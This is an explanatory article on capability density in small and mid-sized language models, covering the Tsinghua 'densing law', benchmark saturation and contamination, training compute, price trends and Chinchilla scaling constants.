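# Capability density in small and mid-sized language models: measured growth and forecasts compared

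## Background: model size, training and test scores

Capability density measures how much a language model can do for its size. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots and coding assistants run on language models. Since 2023, models small enough for a home computer have reached test scores that only the largest models could reach before, and researchers have tried to measure and predict this change.

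### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A model's size is its number of parameters, N, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually put the size in the model's name, so Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters. Training text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of 16.2 billion words that came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

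During training the program predicts the next token, compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts every parameter slightly to make the real text more probable. The arithmetic this takes is the training compute, C, and a simple count gives a good estimate of it. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4N. A token therefore costs about 6N operations, and the whole run costs

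C ≈ 6ND.

Training a language model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the case of Llama 3 8B, this gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives the same figure, which is about 53 times the number of operations for the 8-billion-parameter model.

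A model's parameter count depends on whether it includes the embeddings, the tables that hold a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left them out, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. Including embeddings hardly changes the count for a very large model, but it can change a small model's count a lot. Google DeepMind lists the smallest model in its open Gemma 4 family at 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion with embeddings, so any measure that divides this model's ability by its size will differ by a factor of more than two depending on which count is used.

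Training reduces a model's loss, which is measured on unseen text as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of 1.39. No model reaches zero loss, because text is not fully predictable. Loss falls smoothly but slowly with size, by about 5% for each doubling of parameters in the fits of Kaplan and colleagues. It also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, so losses from different model families are not directly comparable. This is one reason comparisons across companies mostly use test scores.

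### Base models, post-trained models and mixtures of experts

Training on next-token prediction alone produces a base model, which does not reliably follow instructions. All later training is called post-training, and it uses examples of good answers, human judgments of which answer is better, and extra practice in skills such as coding. Post-training changes a model's scores without changing its size. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 35.4% on the MMLU-Pro test, which covers a broad range of knowledge and reasoning, while the post-trained version scored 41.0%. Comparing one company's base model with another's post-trained model would therefore give the second an advantage unrelated to its size.

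Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Gemma 4 lets users turn this on or off. Reasoning can raise scores considerably, as when GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, gained 19% on MMLU-Pro by working step by step. Each token of reasoning takes as much computation as a token of the answer. Parameter count is a guide to the computation per token, but a small model that reasons at length may use more computation per question than a larger one that answers at once.

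A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. One Gemma 4 model has 128 experts, of which it uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on. It has 25.2 billion parameters in total, but only 3.8 billion are active for any one token. According to Google DeepMind, it runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model. It still takes up nearly as much memory as a dense model of its full size, since any expert may be needed for the next token. Whether to call it a 4B or a 25B model depends on whether speed or memory is the constraint. In the formula for training compute, 6ND, N is the number of active parameters.

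### What counts as small, and why size matters

"Small" here means up to about 10 billion parameters and "mid-sized" about 10 to 40 billion. The upper limit is about the most that a single consumer graphics card can run. The card must hold the whole model in its memory, and the memory required is the number of parameters times the space each one takes. Google puts the largest Gemma 4 model, a dense model with 31 billion parameters, at 69.9 gigabytes with 16 bits per parameter, 34.9 with 8 and 17.5 with 4. Storing parameters in fewer bits can reduce quality somewhat, though Google offers versions with training that largely compensates. The top gaming card of 2025, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes. At 4 bits, a 40-billion-parameter model would need about 23 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text it is processing.

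Model size also limits speed, because the card has to read every active parameter from memory to produce each token. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth as up to 1.8 terabytes a second. At that rate, reading 17.5 gigabytes takes about a hundredth of a second, so a single user can expect at most about 100 tokens a second without other speedup techniques. A model half the size would be about twice as fast. The same paper puts the card's price at about $2,000, compared with $25,000 or more for the H100, a data-center chip. Running a model on one's own machine also keeps the text there, which may matter more than price to a law firm or a hospital.

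Price is what most users see, but it is an imperfect substitute for size. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. That estimate combines the effects of better models, cheaper hardware and more competition between sellers, and only the improvement in models is relevant to what a model of fixed size can do.

### The tests

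A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Six benchmarks matter most for comparing small models with large ones.

MMLU is the oldest broad test among them. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathering 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Guessing earns 25%, and they estimated expert performance at about 90%. MMLU-Pro is its harder successor, with 12,032 questions, up to ten options each, and more problems that need reasoning.

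MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a single final answer that a program can check. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports that on a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is an annual contest for strong high-school students, with new problems each year that are comparable in difficulty to the hardest in MATH.

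GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, chosen from a pool of 448 because experts can answer them and everyone else finds them hard. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts scored 65% on the full pool, while skilled non-experts scored 34% even with half an hour of web searching per question. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each ask for a short Python function. An answer is counted as right only if it passes a set of automatic tests.

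Some of these test sets are small enough for chance to affect scores noticeably. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 50% has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, and a three-point lead is little evidence that one model is better than another.

A test also stops being informative at both ends of its range. At the top, scores become so high that the test no longer separates models, which is called saturation. MMLU saturated early. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and a year later most leading models were still at 86% to 87%, which is why Wang and colleagues built the harder MMLU-Pro. Errors in MMLU were also part of what limited scores, as their reviewers found 350 wrong answers in the key to the questions they wanted to reuse. MMLU-Pro soon saturated too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows the 15 best models all at 87% or more by early 2026. At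 the bottom, a score at the level of guessing does not show whether a model is slightly or far short of the ability being tested. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Llama 3.1 8B at 26% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%.

Saturated benchmarks make small models look closer to large ones than they are, because the large models have little room left to score higher. On MMLU-Pro, the Gemma 4 models with 31 and 12 billion parameters look close, at 85.2% and 77.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert questions, they score 19.5% and 5.2%.

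Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers leak into the training data, so that a model can score by recall. Public tests are all over the web, and developers train on much of the web. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand for this reason, after finding more than ten public code repositories with solutions to problems from one popular programming site. That helped in 2021, but the problems have been public ever since, so later models may have trained on them. AIME is better protected as long as the year's problems are newer than the model. Outsiders have difficulty settling accusations of contamination. In 2025 critics suggested that Meta might have trained its Llama 4 model on benchmark test data, and Meta disputed it.

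A developer can also raise a score without any leak, by training on questions of the same type. Meta tested this by adding the official practice problems of MATH and of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, at the end of training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved by 6.4% on held-out MATH questions and 24.0% on held-out GSM8K questions, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. Meta says it kept such practice sets out of the models' actual training data, but other developers may not, and the experiment suggests that developers of small models have the most to gain from using them. Epoch AI similarly says that small open models are more likely to be optimized for particular benchmarks, so they may trail the leading models by more in real use than their scores suggest.

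### What it means for a forecast to be too low

A forecast of a number, such as the best score on MATH by a certain date, usually gives a median and an interval around it. The forecaster considers the result equally likely to fall above or below the median. An 80% interval should contain the result eight times in ten, with the result above it one time in ten and below it one time in ten. A forecast of whether an event will happen is given as a probability.

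A single result above a forecast's median is weak evidence that the forecast was too low, because even a perfect forecaster would see half of all results land there. A result above the top of an 80% interval is stronger evidence, and a run of them is stronger still, though forecasts on related questions tend to miss together and should not count as independent failures. One occurrence of an event does not refute a forecast that gave it a 10% chance. When the quantity is a cost, a date or the number of parameters needed, a forecast that expected too little progress gives a number that is too high.

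In the MATH paper, the models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, with little benefit from size. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if the trend held, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. In July 2024 Meta reported 51.9% for a model with 8 × 10⁹ parameters. The calculation assumed that only size would change, and the paper concluded that progress would need new methods, so it would be unfair to call it a failed prediction. The paper also included an early sign of where some of the gains would come from. With extra training on mathematical exercises, a model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well as one 130 times larger.

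Capability density is based on comparing a model with the larger one it matches. It helps answer the first of two questions: how much more can a model of a given size do than its predecessors could? On MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 26.0% in 2020, no better than guessing, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4% in 2024. (Size did not fully determine scores even in 2020, when an 11-billion-parameter model specially trained to answer questions scored 48.9%.) The second question is whether anyone predicted this growth. Measuring the growth doesn't answer that, because forecasters may have expected fast growth or may be surprised even by slow growth. A forecast of the best score by any model, regardless of size, is also not a forecast about small models, even if a small model later passes the predicted score.

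## Capability density: definition, measured growth and objections

A model's capability density is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to match its test score, divided by the model's own number of parameters. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. Xiao Chaojun and colleagues at Tsinghua University introduced the measure in December 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version of their paper in November 2025. They found that the highest density among open models, whose parameters anyone can download, doubles about every three and a half months, and they named this the densing law.

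The measure rests on the hypothesis that models of different sizes should have the same density if developers make them by the same process and train them fully. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, describes this hypothesis by analogy with manufacturing. Density would then depend on the data, the architecture and the training method, and researchers could use it to compare one company's 4-billion-parameter model with another's 70-billion-parameter model.

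### From a test score to an effective size

Nobody has a reference model of every possible size, so the team trained a few small ones and fitted curves to predict how larger ones would perform. Test scores are hard to extrapolate directly because, on a difficult test, they stay at the level of guessing across a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. Loss falls smoothly with size even where scores are flat, so the team predicted loss from size and then score from loss.

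The reference models have between 0.005 and 0.8 billion parameters. The team measured each one's loss on the answers to test questions, that is, how improbable the model finds the right answer once it has read the question. They then fitted the formula

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β),

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and a, b, α and β are constants that the fit determines. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the training data grow.

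An S-shaped curve then links loss to score:

S = d + c / (1 + e^(γ(L − m))).

Here d is the score at very high loss, usually the score from guessing, and c is the height of the curve above d. The constant m is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and γ sets its steepness. The team also used models from its own MiniCPM-3 family, including versions saved partway through training, to fit the curve. They fitted it on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and tested it on two with tens of billions, whose scores it predicted well.

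To find a model's density, one runs both steps backwards. The model's score gives a loss, and the loss gives the size of the reference model that would have it, with D fixed at 1 trillion tokens:

N̂ = (a / (L − bD^(−β)))^(1/α).

N̂ is the effective parameter size, and the density is N̂/N.

To illustrate with invented constants, suppose the data term is 0.20 at 1 trillion tokens and the loss curve is L = 0.60 × N^(−1/4) + 0.20, with N in billions of parameters. A reference model with 1 billion parameters then has a loss of 0.80, and one with 16 billion has a loss of 0.50. Suppose also that the test has four options per question, so guessing earns 25%, and that the score curve is S = 0.25 + 0.70 / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.50))).

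For example, a real model might have 4 billion parameters and score 60%. On the score curve, 60% corresponds to a loss of 0.50, which corresponds to 16 billion parameters on the loss curve. The model's density is therefore 16/4 = 4. A 32-billion-parameter model with the same score would have a density of 16/32 = 0.5.

### The measured growth

The first version of the study covered 29 open base models, starting with Meta's Llama 1 of February 2023. Most earlier open models scored too low on the chosen tests to be informative. The five tests were MMLU, BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks), MATH, HumanEval and MBPP (a set of short Python problems). The team took scores from the developers' reports where possible. They left out post-trained models, partly because post-training examples may resemble the test questions.

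Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, so a reference model less than a tenth of its size would match it. Two models of 2024, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B, reached about 3. The team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density so far,

ln(ρ_max) = At + B,

with t in days since the release of Llama 1. They found A ≈ 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of ln(2)/0.0073, or about 95 days. At that rate density grows about 14-fold a year. The endpoints roughly agree: going from below 0.1 to 3 is at least a 30-fold rise, and it took about 18 months, in which the fitted line rises nearly 60-fold.

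The published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about 11-fold growth a year. Compounded over two years, doubling every 3.5 months multiplies density by about 116, compared with about 200 for doubling every 95 days.

The team credits most of the growth to larger and cleaner training sets, citing the increase from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They found that the strongest models were not the densest. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models of its time but fell short of the highest density. The team attributes this to the difficulty of fully training so large a model. Its developers trained it on about 39 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900. Without the hypothesis's condition that models be "fully trained", these two models, made by the same company with nearly the same recipe, would count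 as evidence against equal density.

The team also reports that growth sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, based on MMLU scores alone for models going back to GPT-3. The slope was about 0.0048 per day before ChatGPT and 0.0073 after, so the doubling time fell from about 144 days to 95. They suggest this happened because investment rose and good open models let more researchers take part. Both explanations are plausible, but the earlier slope is less reliable because some models of that period scored barely above guessing on MMLU. In the invented example above, a score of 26% corresponds to a reference model with about 0.5 billion parameters and a score of 28% to one with 0.9 billion, so lucky guesses could nearly double a model's effective size.

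If the law holds, a developer will be able to match today's densest models with half the parameters three to four months from now. The team also assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. Combining the two trends, they estimate that the largest effective model size that a chip of fixed price can run doubles every 88 days. Including the growth in computing power is doubtful for home computers, since a faster chip with the same memory holds no more parameters.

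Several of the authors work for ModelBest, which develops the small MiniCPM models and so has an interest in showing that small models improve quickly. One of the two densest models in the first version is ModelBest's, but the other is Google's, and the method is public enough for others to examine.

### Density and price

A smaller model needs less computation per token, so rising density should make a given level of ability cheaper. The team cites falling prices as support. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022. By August 2024, Google charged $0.075 for a better model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. That is a 266-fold drop, or a halving about every 2.6 months. Prices fell faster than density rose, and the team attributes the difference to better software for running models.

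Model size may explain less of this fall in price than the comparison suggests. In Epoch AI's price data, the first tenfold drop took just over three months, ending when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 in March 2023. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the cut came from a smaller model rather than a lower profit margin. From March 2023 to October 2024, when Google offered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B at $0.07, the price of GPT-3.5-level performance on MMLU halved about every four months.

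Prices have also fallen at very different speeds for different levels of ability. Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year, though GPT-4 scored only 33% there, not far above guessing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) summarizes the finding as a more than tenfold drop in the price of equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch AI is unsure whether they will continue.

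*The Price of Progress* gives a slower estimate, five- to tenfold a year, partly because it counts the cost of running a whole test, including every token that reasoning models generate. Rates measured this way still vary widely. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. To isolate technical progress, the paper uses only open models, which leave little room for a markup because any company can host them, and then divides out the falling price of hardware. This leaves about threefold a year, which includes gains from better data and distillation as well as better algorithms.

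In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues from the same MIT group split the price of a given quality into the number of active parameters it takes and the cost of running each parameter. Only the number of parameters relates to density. When they fitted trends to the cheapest open models in each band of MMLU-Pro scores, prices fell about 12-fold a year on average. That is close to the 11-fold annual growth in density implied by a doubling time of 3.5 months, but part of the price drop comes from lower running costs per parameter, so density may have grown somewhat more slowly. When they used all open models with mid-range scores, not only the cheapest, prices fell just three- to fourfold a year.

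*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, with no clear trend for flagship models. These figures do not bear on capability density because they track prices within a product class, and an economy model of 2026 can do far more than one of 2023.

### The reference models and the ends of the scale

Critics have called the densing law suspicious, partly because the team calibrated it on tiny models of its own. The largest of these reference models has 0.8 billion parameters. A density of 3 gives Gemma-2-9B an effective size of about 27 billion, 34 times as large. The team's check against models with tens of billions of parameters tested the step from loss to score, but not the step from size to loss, which requires the long extrapolation.

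In the invented example, suppose the true exponent is 0.22 instead of 0.25, and the curve still gives the same loss at 0.8 billion parameters. The model that scored 60% would then have an effective size of 24 billion parameters instead of 16 billion. The growth rate would change less. Among models of equal actual size, the doubling time is proportional to the exponent α, so an estimate of 95 days would become 84. An error that multiplied every effective size by the same factor would not change the doubling time. The extrapolation is therefore a good reason to distrust the density of any single model, but a weaker reason to doubt that density has grown quickly.

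Scores near the top of a test cause a different problem. The score curve flattens there, so a small gain in score corresponds to a huge gain in effective size. With the same invented curves, a model with 4 billion parameters would have these densities:

| Test score | Effective size | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 billion | 4 |
| 65% | 24 billion | 6 |
| 85% | about 600 billion | about 150 |
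| 90% | about 36 trillion | about 9,000 |

Raising the score from 60% to 65% multiplies the effective size by 1.5, while raising it from 85% to 90% multiplies it by about 60. Above 91.7%, density is undefined because even an infinitely large reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would score lower. Density is only meaningful on tests that would still be hard for much larger reference models, and MMLU was already saturated by 2024. The team acknowledges that researchers will have to keep replacing the tests. The estimated doubling time became slightly longer when the team added the models of late 2024 and early 2025, whereas distortion from saturation would be expected to shorten it as scores rose.

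### Record holders and practice on the tests

The team fits its line to the highest density reached by each date and ignores all other models. This suits someone who wants to know what the best available small model can do. But a record can only rise, so a line through records tends to fit well. The team's fit has an R² of 0.912, meaning that the line accounts for about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the record. This is therefore less impressive than it would be for a random selection of models. Records also rise when more developers release more models, even if the typical model does not improve. Some critics accuse the team of using statistical tricks that inflate the significance of the result, but they have not explained the charge.

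The price studies give a rough idea of how much the measured trend depends on looking only at the best models. In *The Price of Progress*, prices fell almost half as fast across all models as among those offering the best score for their price. The gap in Gundlach and colleagues' estimates was larger. If density behaves the same way, the typical open model has improved much more slowly than the law implies, though nobody has published that calculation.

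Choosing the best performers also means choosing the models that developers prepared most thoroughly for the tests. The Tsinghua team excluded post-trained models for this reason, but notes that many developers now include question-and-answer data when training base models too. The team left that problem for later work.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2024) measured how much training on test-like tasks can affect benchmark scores. The study split 56 models into those from before and after November 2023 and compared models with equal training compute. The newer models led by an average of 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems. After all the models received the same additional training on tasks like those in each test, the newer ones no longer had a lead.

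This is strong evidence against reading the densing law as a measure of general ability, since MMLU is one of the law's five tests and the dividing date falls within the period it covers. It does not show that the newer models cheated, because practice can make a model better at answering multiple-choice questions, which helps users who have such questions. It also does not show how much of the growth in density would remain after equal practice, because density compares models of equal size, and newer models of a given size have usually had much more training compute. Small models may gain the most from practice, as Meta's experiment with Llama 3 suggested.

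*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found text in Olmo 3's training data that resembles test questions without copying them. The paper stresses that Olmo's developers are unusually open about their data and that other models may be no cleaner. It concludes that benchmark gains are partly shallow, "not that they are illusory". The same seems true of gains in density. The Tsinghua team plans to use newly written tests, which would reduce the problem while the tests remain new.

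### Training compute

The most important objection is that the law does not control for training compute. The reference curve holds training data at 1 trillion tokens, but the models compared with it may have been trained on 15 trillion or more, so any benefit from the extra tokens counts as density.

In the invented example, suppose the data term also has an exponent of 1/4, so it falls from 0.20 to 0.10 when the training data grow from 1 trillion to 16 trillion tokens. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 16 trillion tokens with the reference recipe, has a loss of 0.60 × 4^(−1/4) + 0.10, or about 0.52. A reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need 11.7 billion parameters to reach that loss. The smaller model's density is therefore about 2.9, even though its architecture, data quality and training method are the same as the reference model's.

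This is also why density differs from training efficiency, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. By the 6ND formula, training this 4-billion-parameter model takes 3.8 × 10²³ operations, while training the 11.7-billion-parameter reference model it matches would take 7 × 10²². The smaller model is almost three times as dense but took more than five times as much compute to train. The extra compute hardly matters to users, because the developer has already paid for it and the smaller model is cheaper to run. It does matter for forecasts, because developers can keep adding tokens only while they can afford the compute and find useful text.

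Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) do control for compute in their comparison, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for about 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and tested about 2,000 more. For each test, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of training compute. Their compute figure covers training the base model but not post-training. They fitted this upper limit on models from one period and checked whether models from the next period exceeded it.

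On four of the six tests, later models did not exceed the earlier upper limit more often than expected. These tests were BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. The limit rose over time on the hardest problems in MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. This pattern mostly persisted in models released up to March 2026. Even in mathematics, the later gains came mainly in models that used large amounts of compute, and there was little sign of improvement among models that used less.

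Zhang and colleagues get quite a different result when they hold the number of parameters fixed instead. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper limit rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and the latest models in their data. With training compute fixed, it rose clearly on only one of these tests. More compute per parameter can account for the difference. Training 13 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, and training them on 15 trillion takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

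This comparison does not settle how much of the densing law is due to extra compute. Its first period runs to June 2024, which covers most of the time in which density rose from below 0.1 to about 3. Any improvement at fixed compute within that period would not show up as a change between periods. The models are also post-trained, while the Tsinghua team's are not. Still, for tests of broad knowledge and general reasoning, the evidence from mid-2024 on favors the view that small models improved largely because developers trained them for longer. Mathematics is the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues tested for contamination there by checking whether models released after the 2025 AIME did better on it than their scores on older mathematics problems would predict. They found a small positive difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15), so contamination probably does not explain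 most of the progress in mathematics, though it may explain some.

The Tsinghua team presents density as a guide to what a model of a given size can do and does not claim that it measures compute efficiency. On that reading, the objection changes the explanation of the growth more than the growth itself. The team accepts a related criticism, that a parameter count leaves out the computation a model uses for reasoning. They propose that future versions of the measure compare the number of operations a model uses for an answer with the number a reference model would need.

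### Measures without a reference model

Other researchers have tried to measure efficiency without reference models. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) divides a model's accuracy by the power it consumes. For models small enough to run locally, this ratio rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025 through improvements in both models and chips. Density grew far more, but the two measures use different scales. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model that improves from 40% to 80% only doubles its accuracy, while its effective parameter size in the invented example would rise about 40-fold.

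*Information Capacity* (2025) avoids test questions altogether and measures how well a model compresses ordinary text. A computer can store a predictable token in fewer bits, so a model's loss, expressed in bits, is the average size of a token after compression. The measure is

information capacity = (T − L − k) / log₂(F),

where T is the number of bits of original text per token, L is the loss in bits, F is the number of operations per token, and k is a constant for each collection of text. For Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on a mixed collection, T is 33.80, L is 3.59, k is 24 and F is about 1.07 billion. This gives (33.80 − 3.59 − 24)/30, or 0.207.

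Models from one family score nearly the same. The Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all score between 0.203 and 0.207. The Tsinghua team assumes similar consistency across sizes for density. Because the formula uses operations and not parameters, a mixture-of-experts model scores higher for using only some of its parameters at a time. Post-training lowers the score because it makes models worse at predicting plain text, so the paper compares base models.

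A serious weakness of information capacity is that it mostly reflects how a model splits text into tokens. Across the models, its correlation with the average amount of text per token is above 0.98. This can put models in the wrong order, so a ranking by information capacity is a poor substitute for a ranking by density. On the mixed collection, Llama 3.1 8B compresses 32.84 bits of text to 2.82, and the Chinese model GLM-4-9B compresses 34.82 bits to 3.03. Llama compresses the text slightly more and uses less computation per bit of text, yet its information capacity is 0.178, well below GLM's 0.229, because GLM's tokens are longer.

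The losses behind it are more useful, as long as the models split text into tokens in the same way. Qwen2-1.5B, from June 2024, has a loss of 3.272 bits per token on the mixed collection. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on 18 trillion tokens instead of 7 trillion, and Qwen3-1.7B, from April 2025, both have a loss of 3.238. The improvement from Qwen2 to Qwen3 is about 1%, roughly what one would expect from the slightly larger size alone, judging by the difference between the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2. Over the same ten months, the densing law implies a sevenfold rise in the highest density.

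Results from one model family on one collection of text cannot refute the law, because it concerns the best model at each date and its scores on specific tests. But these losses make it hard to believe that small models became several times better at everything. Recall of rare facts, which depends on how much a model can store, has shown no comparable growth either. The Tsinghua team's five tests lean towards mathematics, coding and reasoning, skills that developers can improve by choosing suitable training data.

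## Why training on more data makes small models stronger

Small models have improved partly because developers now train them on far more text than researchers recommended in 2022. The standard estimate of how much the extra text helps comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula is now named after Chinchilla, a larger model they built to test their results.

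### The Chinchilla formula and the rule of 20

The formula predicts loss from parameters and tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with the printed constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however long the training. The third is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. More tokens shrink only the third term, so data can never fully make up for a model's small size.

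With a fixed training budget of C ≈ 6ND, doubling the parameters N means halving the tokens D. The loss is lowest where the gain from slightly more parameters equals the harm from correspondingly fewer tokens, which is where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Since α and β are similar, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate as each other when the budget increases.

Hoffmann and colleagues also looked for the best split without using the formula. In one method, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and picked the size with the lowest loss for each budget. This and a similar method gave about 20 tokens per parameter, or 205 to 220 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the analysis with three ways of counting parameters and finds a ratio near 20 each time.

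Before Chinchilla, developers had mostly followed Kaplan and colleagues, who advised using ten times the compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about one token per parameter. Chinchilla used the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

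The rule of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. It leaves out the compute for using the model afterwards, which is about 2N operations per token regardless of how long the model was trained. A developer who wants to reduce this compute should therefore choose a smaller model and train it for longer.

### An 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would get 160 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, 94 times as many. The printed constants give these losses:

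| Training tokens | E | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 1.69 | 0.175 | 0.299 | 2.164 |
| 15 trillion | 1.69 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.949 |

The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 11.5% to 14.2%. A larger model trained with D = 20N has the same loss if its parameter and data terms also add up to about 0.26. At 60 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, the terms are 0.088 and 0.170. By this calculation, the extra text gives the 8-billion-parameter model the same loss as a 60-billion-parameter model trained by the rule of 20.

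If a model with 8 billion parameters were trained on unlimited text, the data term would fall to zero, leaving only the parameter term, 0.175. A model trained by the rule of 20 would need about 220 billion parameters to match that, which is the most that more data alone could do for the smaller model.

Both figures are probably much too high, because the printed constants are inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart, and the printed formula fitted them badly. Part of the error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical training run. The original team confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of summing them.

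The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the longer training lowers the data term from 0.166 to 0.032, so the 8-billion-parameter model matches one with 33 billion parameters. Even with unlimited data, it would match one with only 53 billion.

A second problem with the 60 billion figure is that it combines a ratio from one method with constants from another. The printed constants imply that the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 70 tokens per parameter. If the larger model is trained at the best ratio under those constants, it needs only about 26 billion parameters to match the small one. The refitted constants imply a ratio of about 20, which agrees with the other two methods, so the inconsistency disappears.

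The refit still relies on runs with at most 500 billion tokens. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest. When they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much further training would help.

The formula's shape may also be wrong. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the two terms gave about three times the error of a formula in which the larger term dominates. In the second formula, extra tokens do little for a model limited mainly by its size. The largest model in the study had 0.8 billion parameters, so applying that formula to 8 billion is a long extrapolation.

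For each set of constants, the table shows how large a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need to be to match an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Constants | 15 trillion tokens | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 60 billion | 220 billion |
| The same constants before rounding | 51 billion | 157 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 33 billion | 53 billion |
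| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 29 billion | 64 billion |
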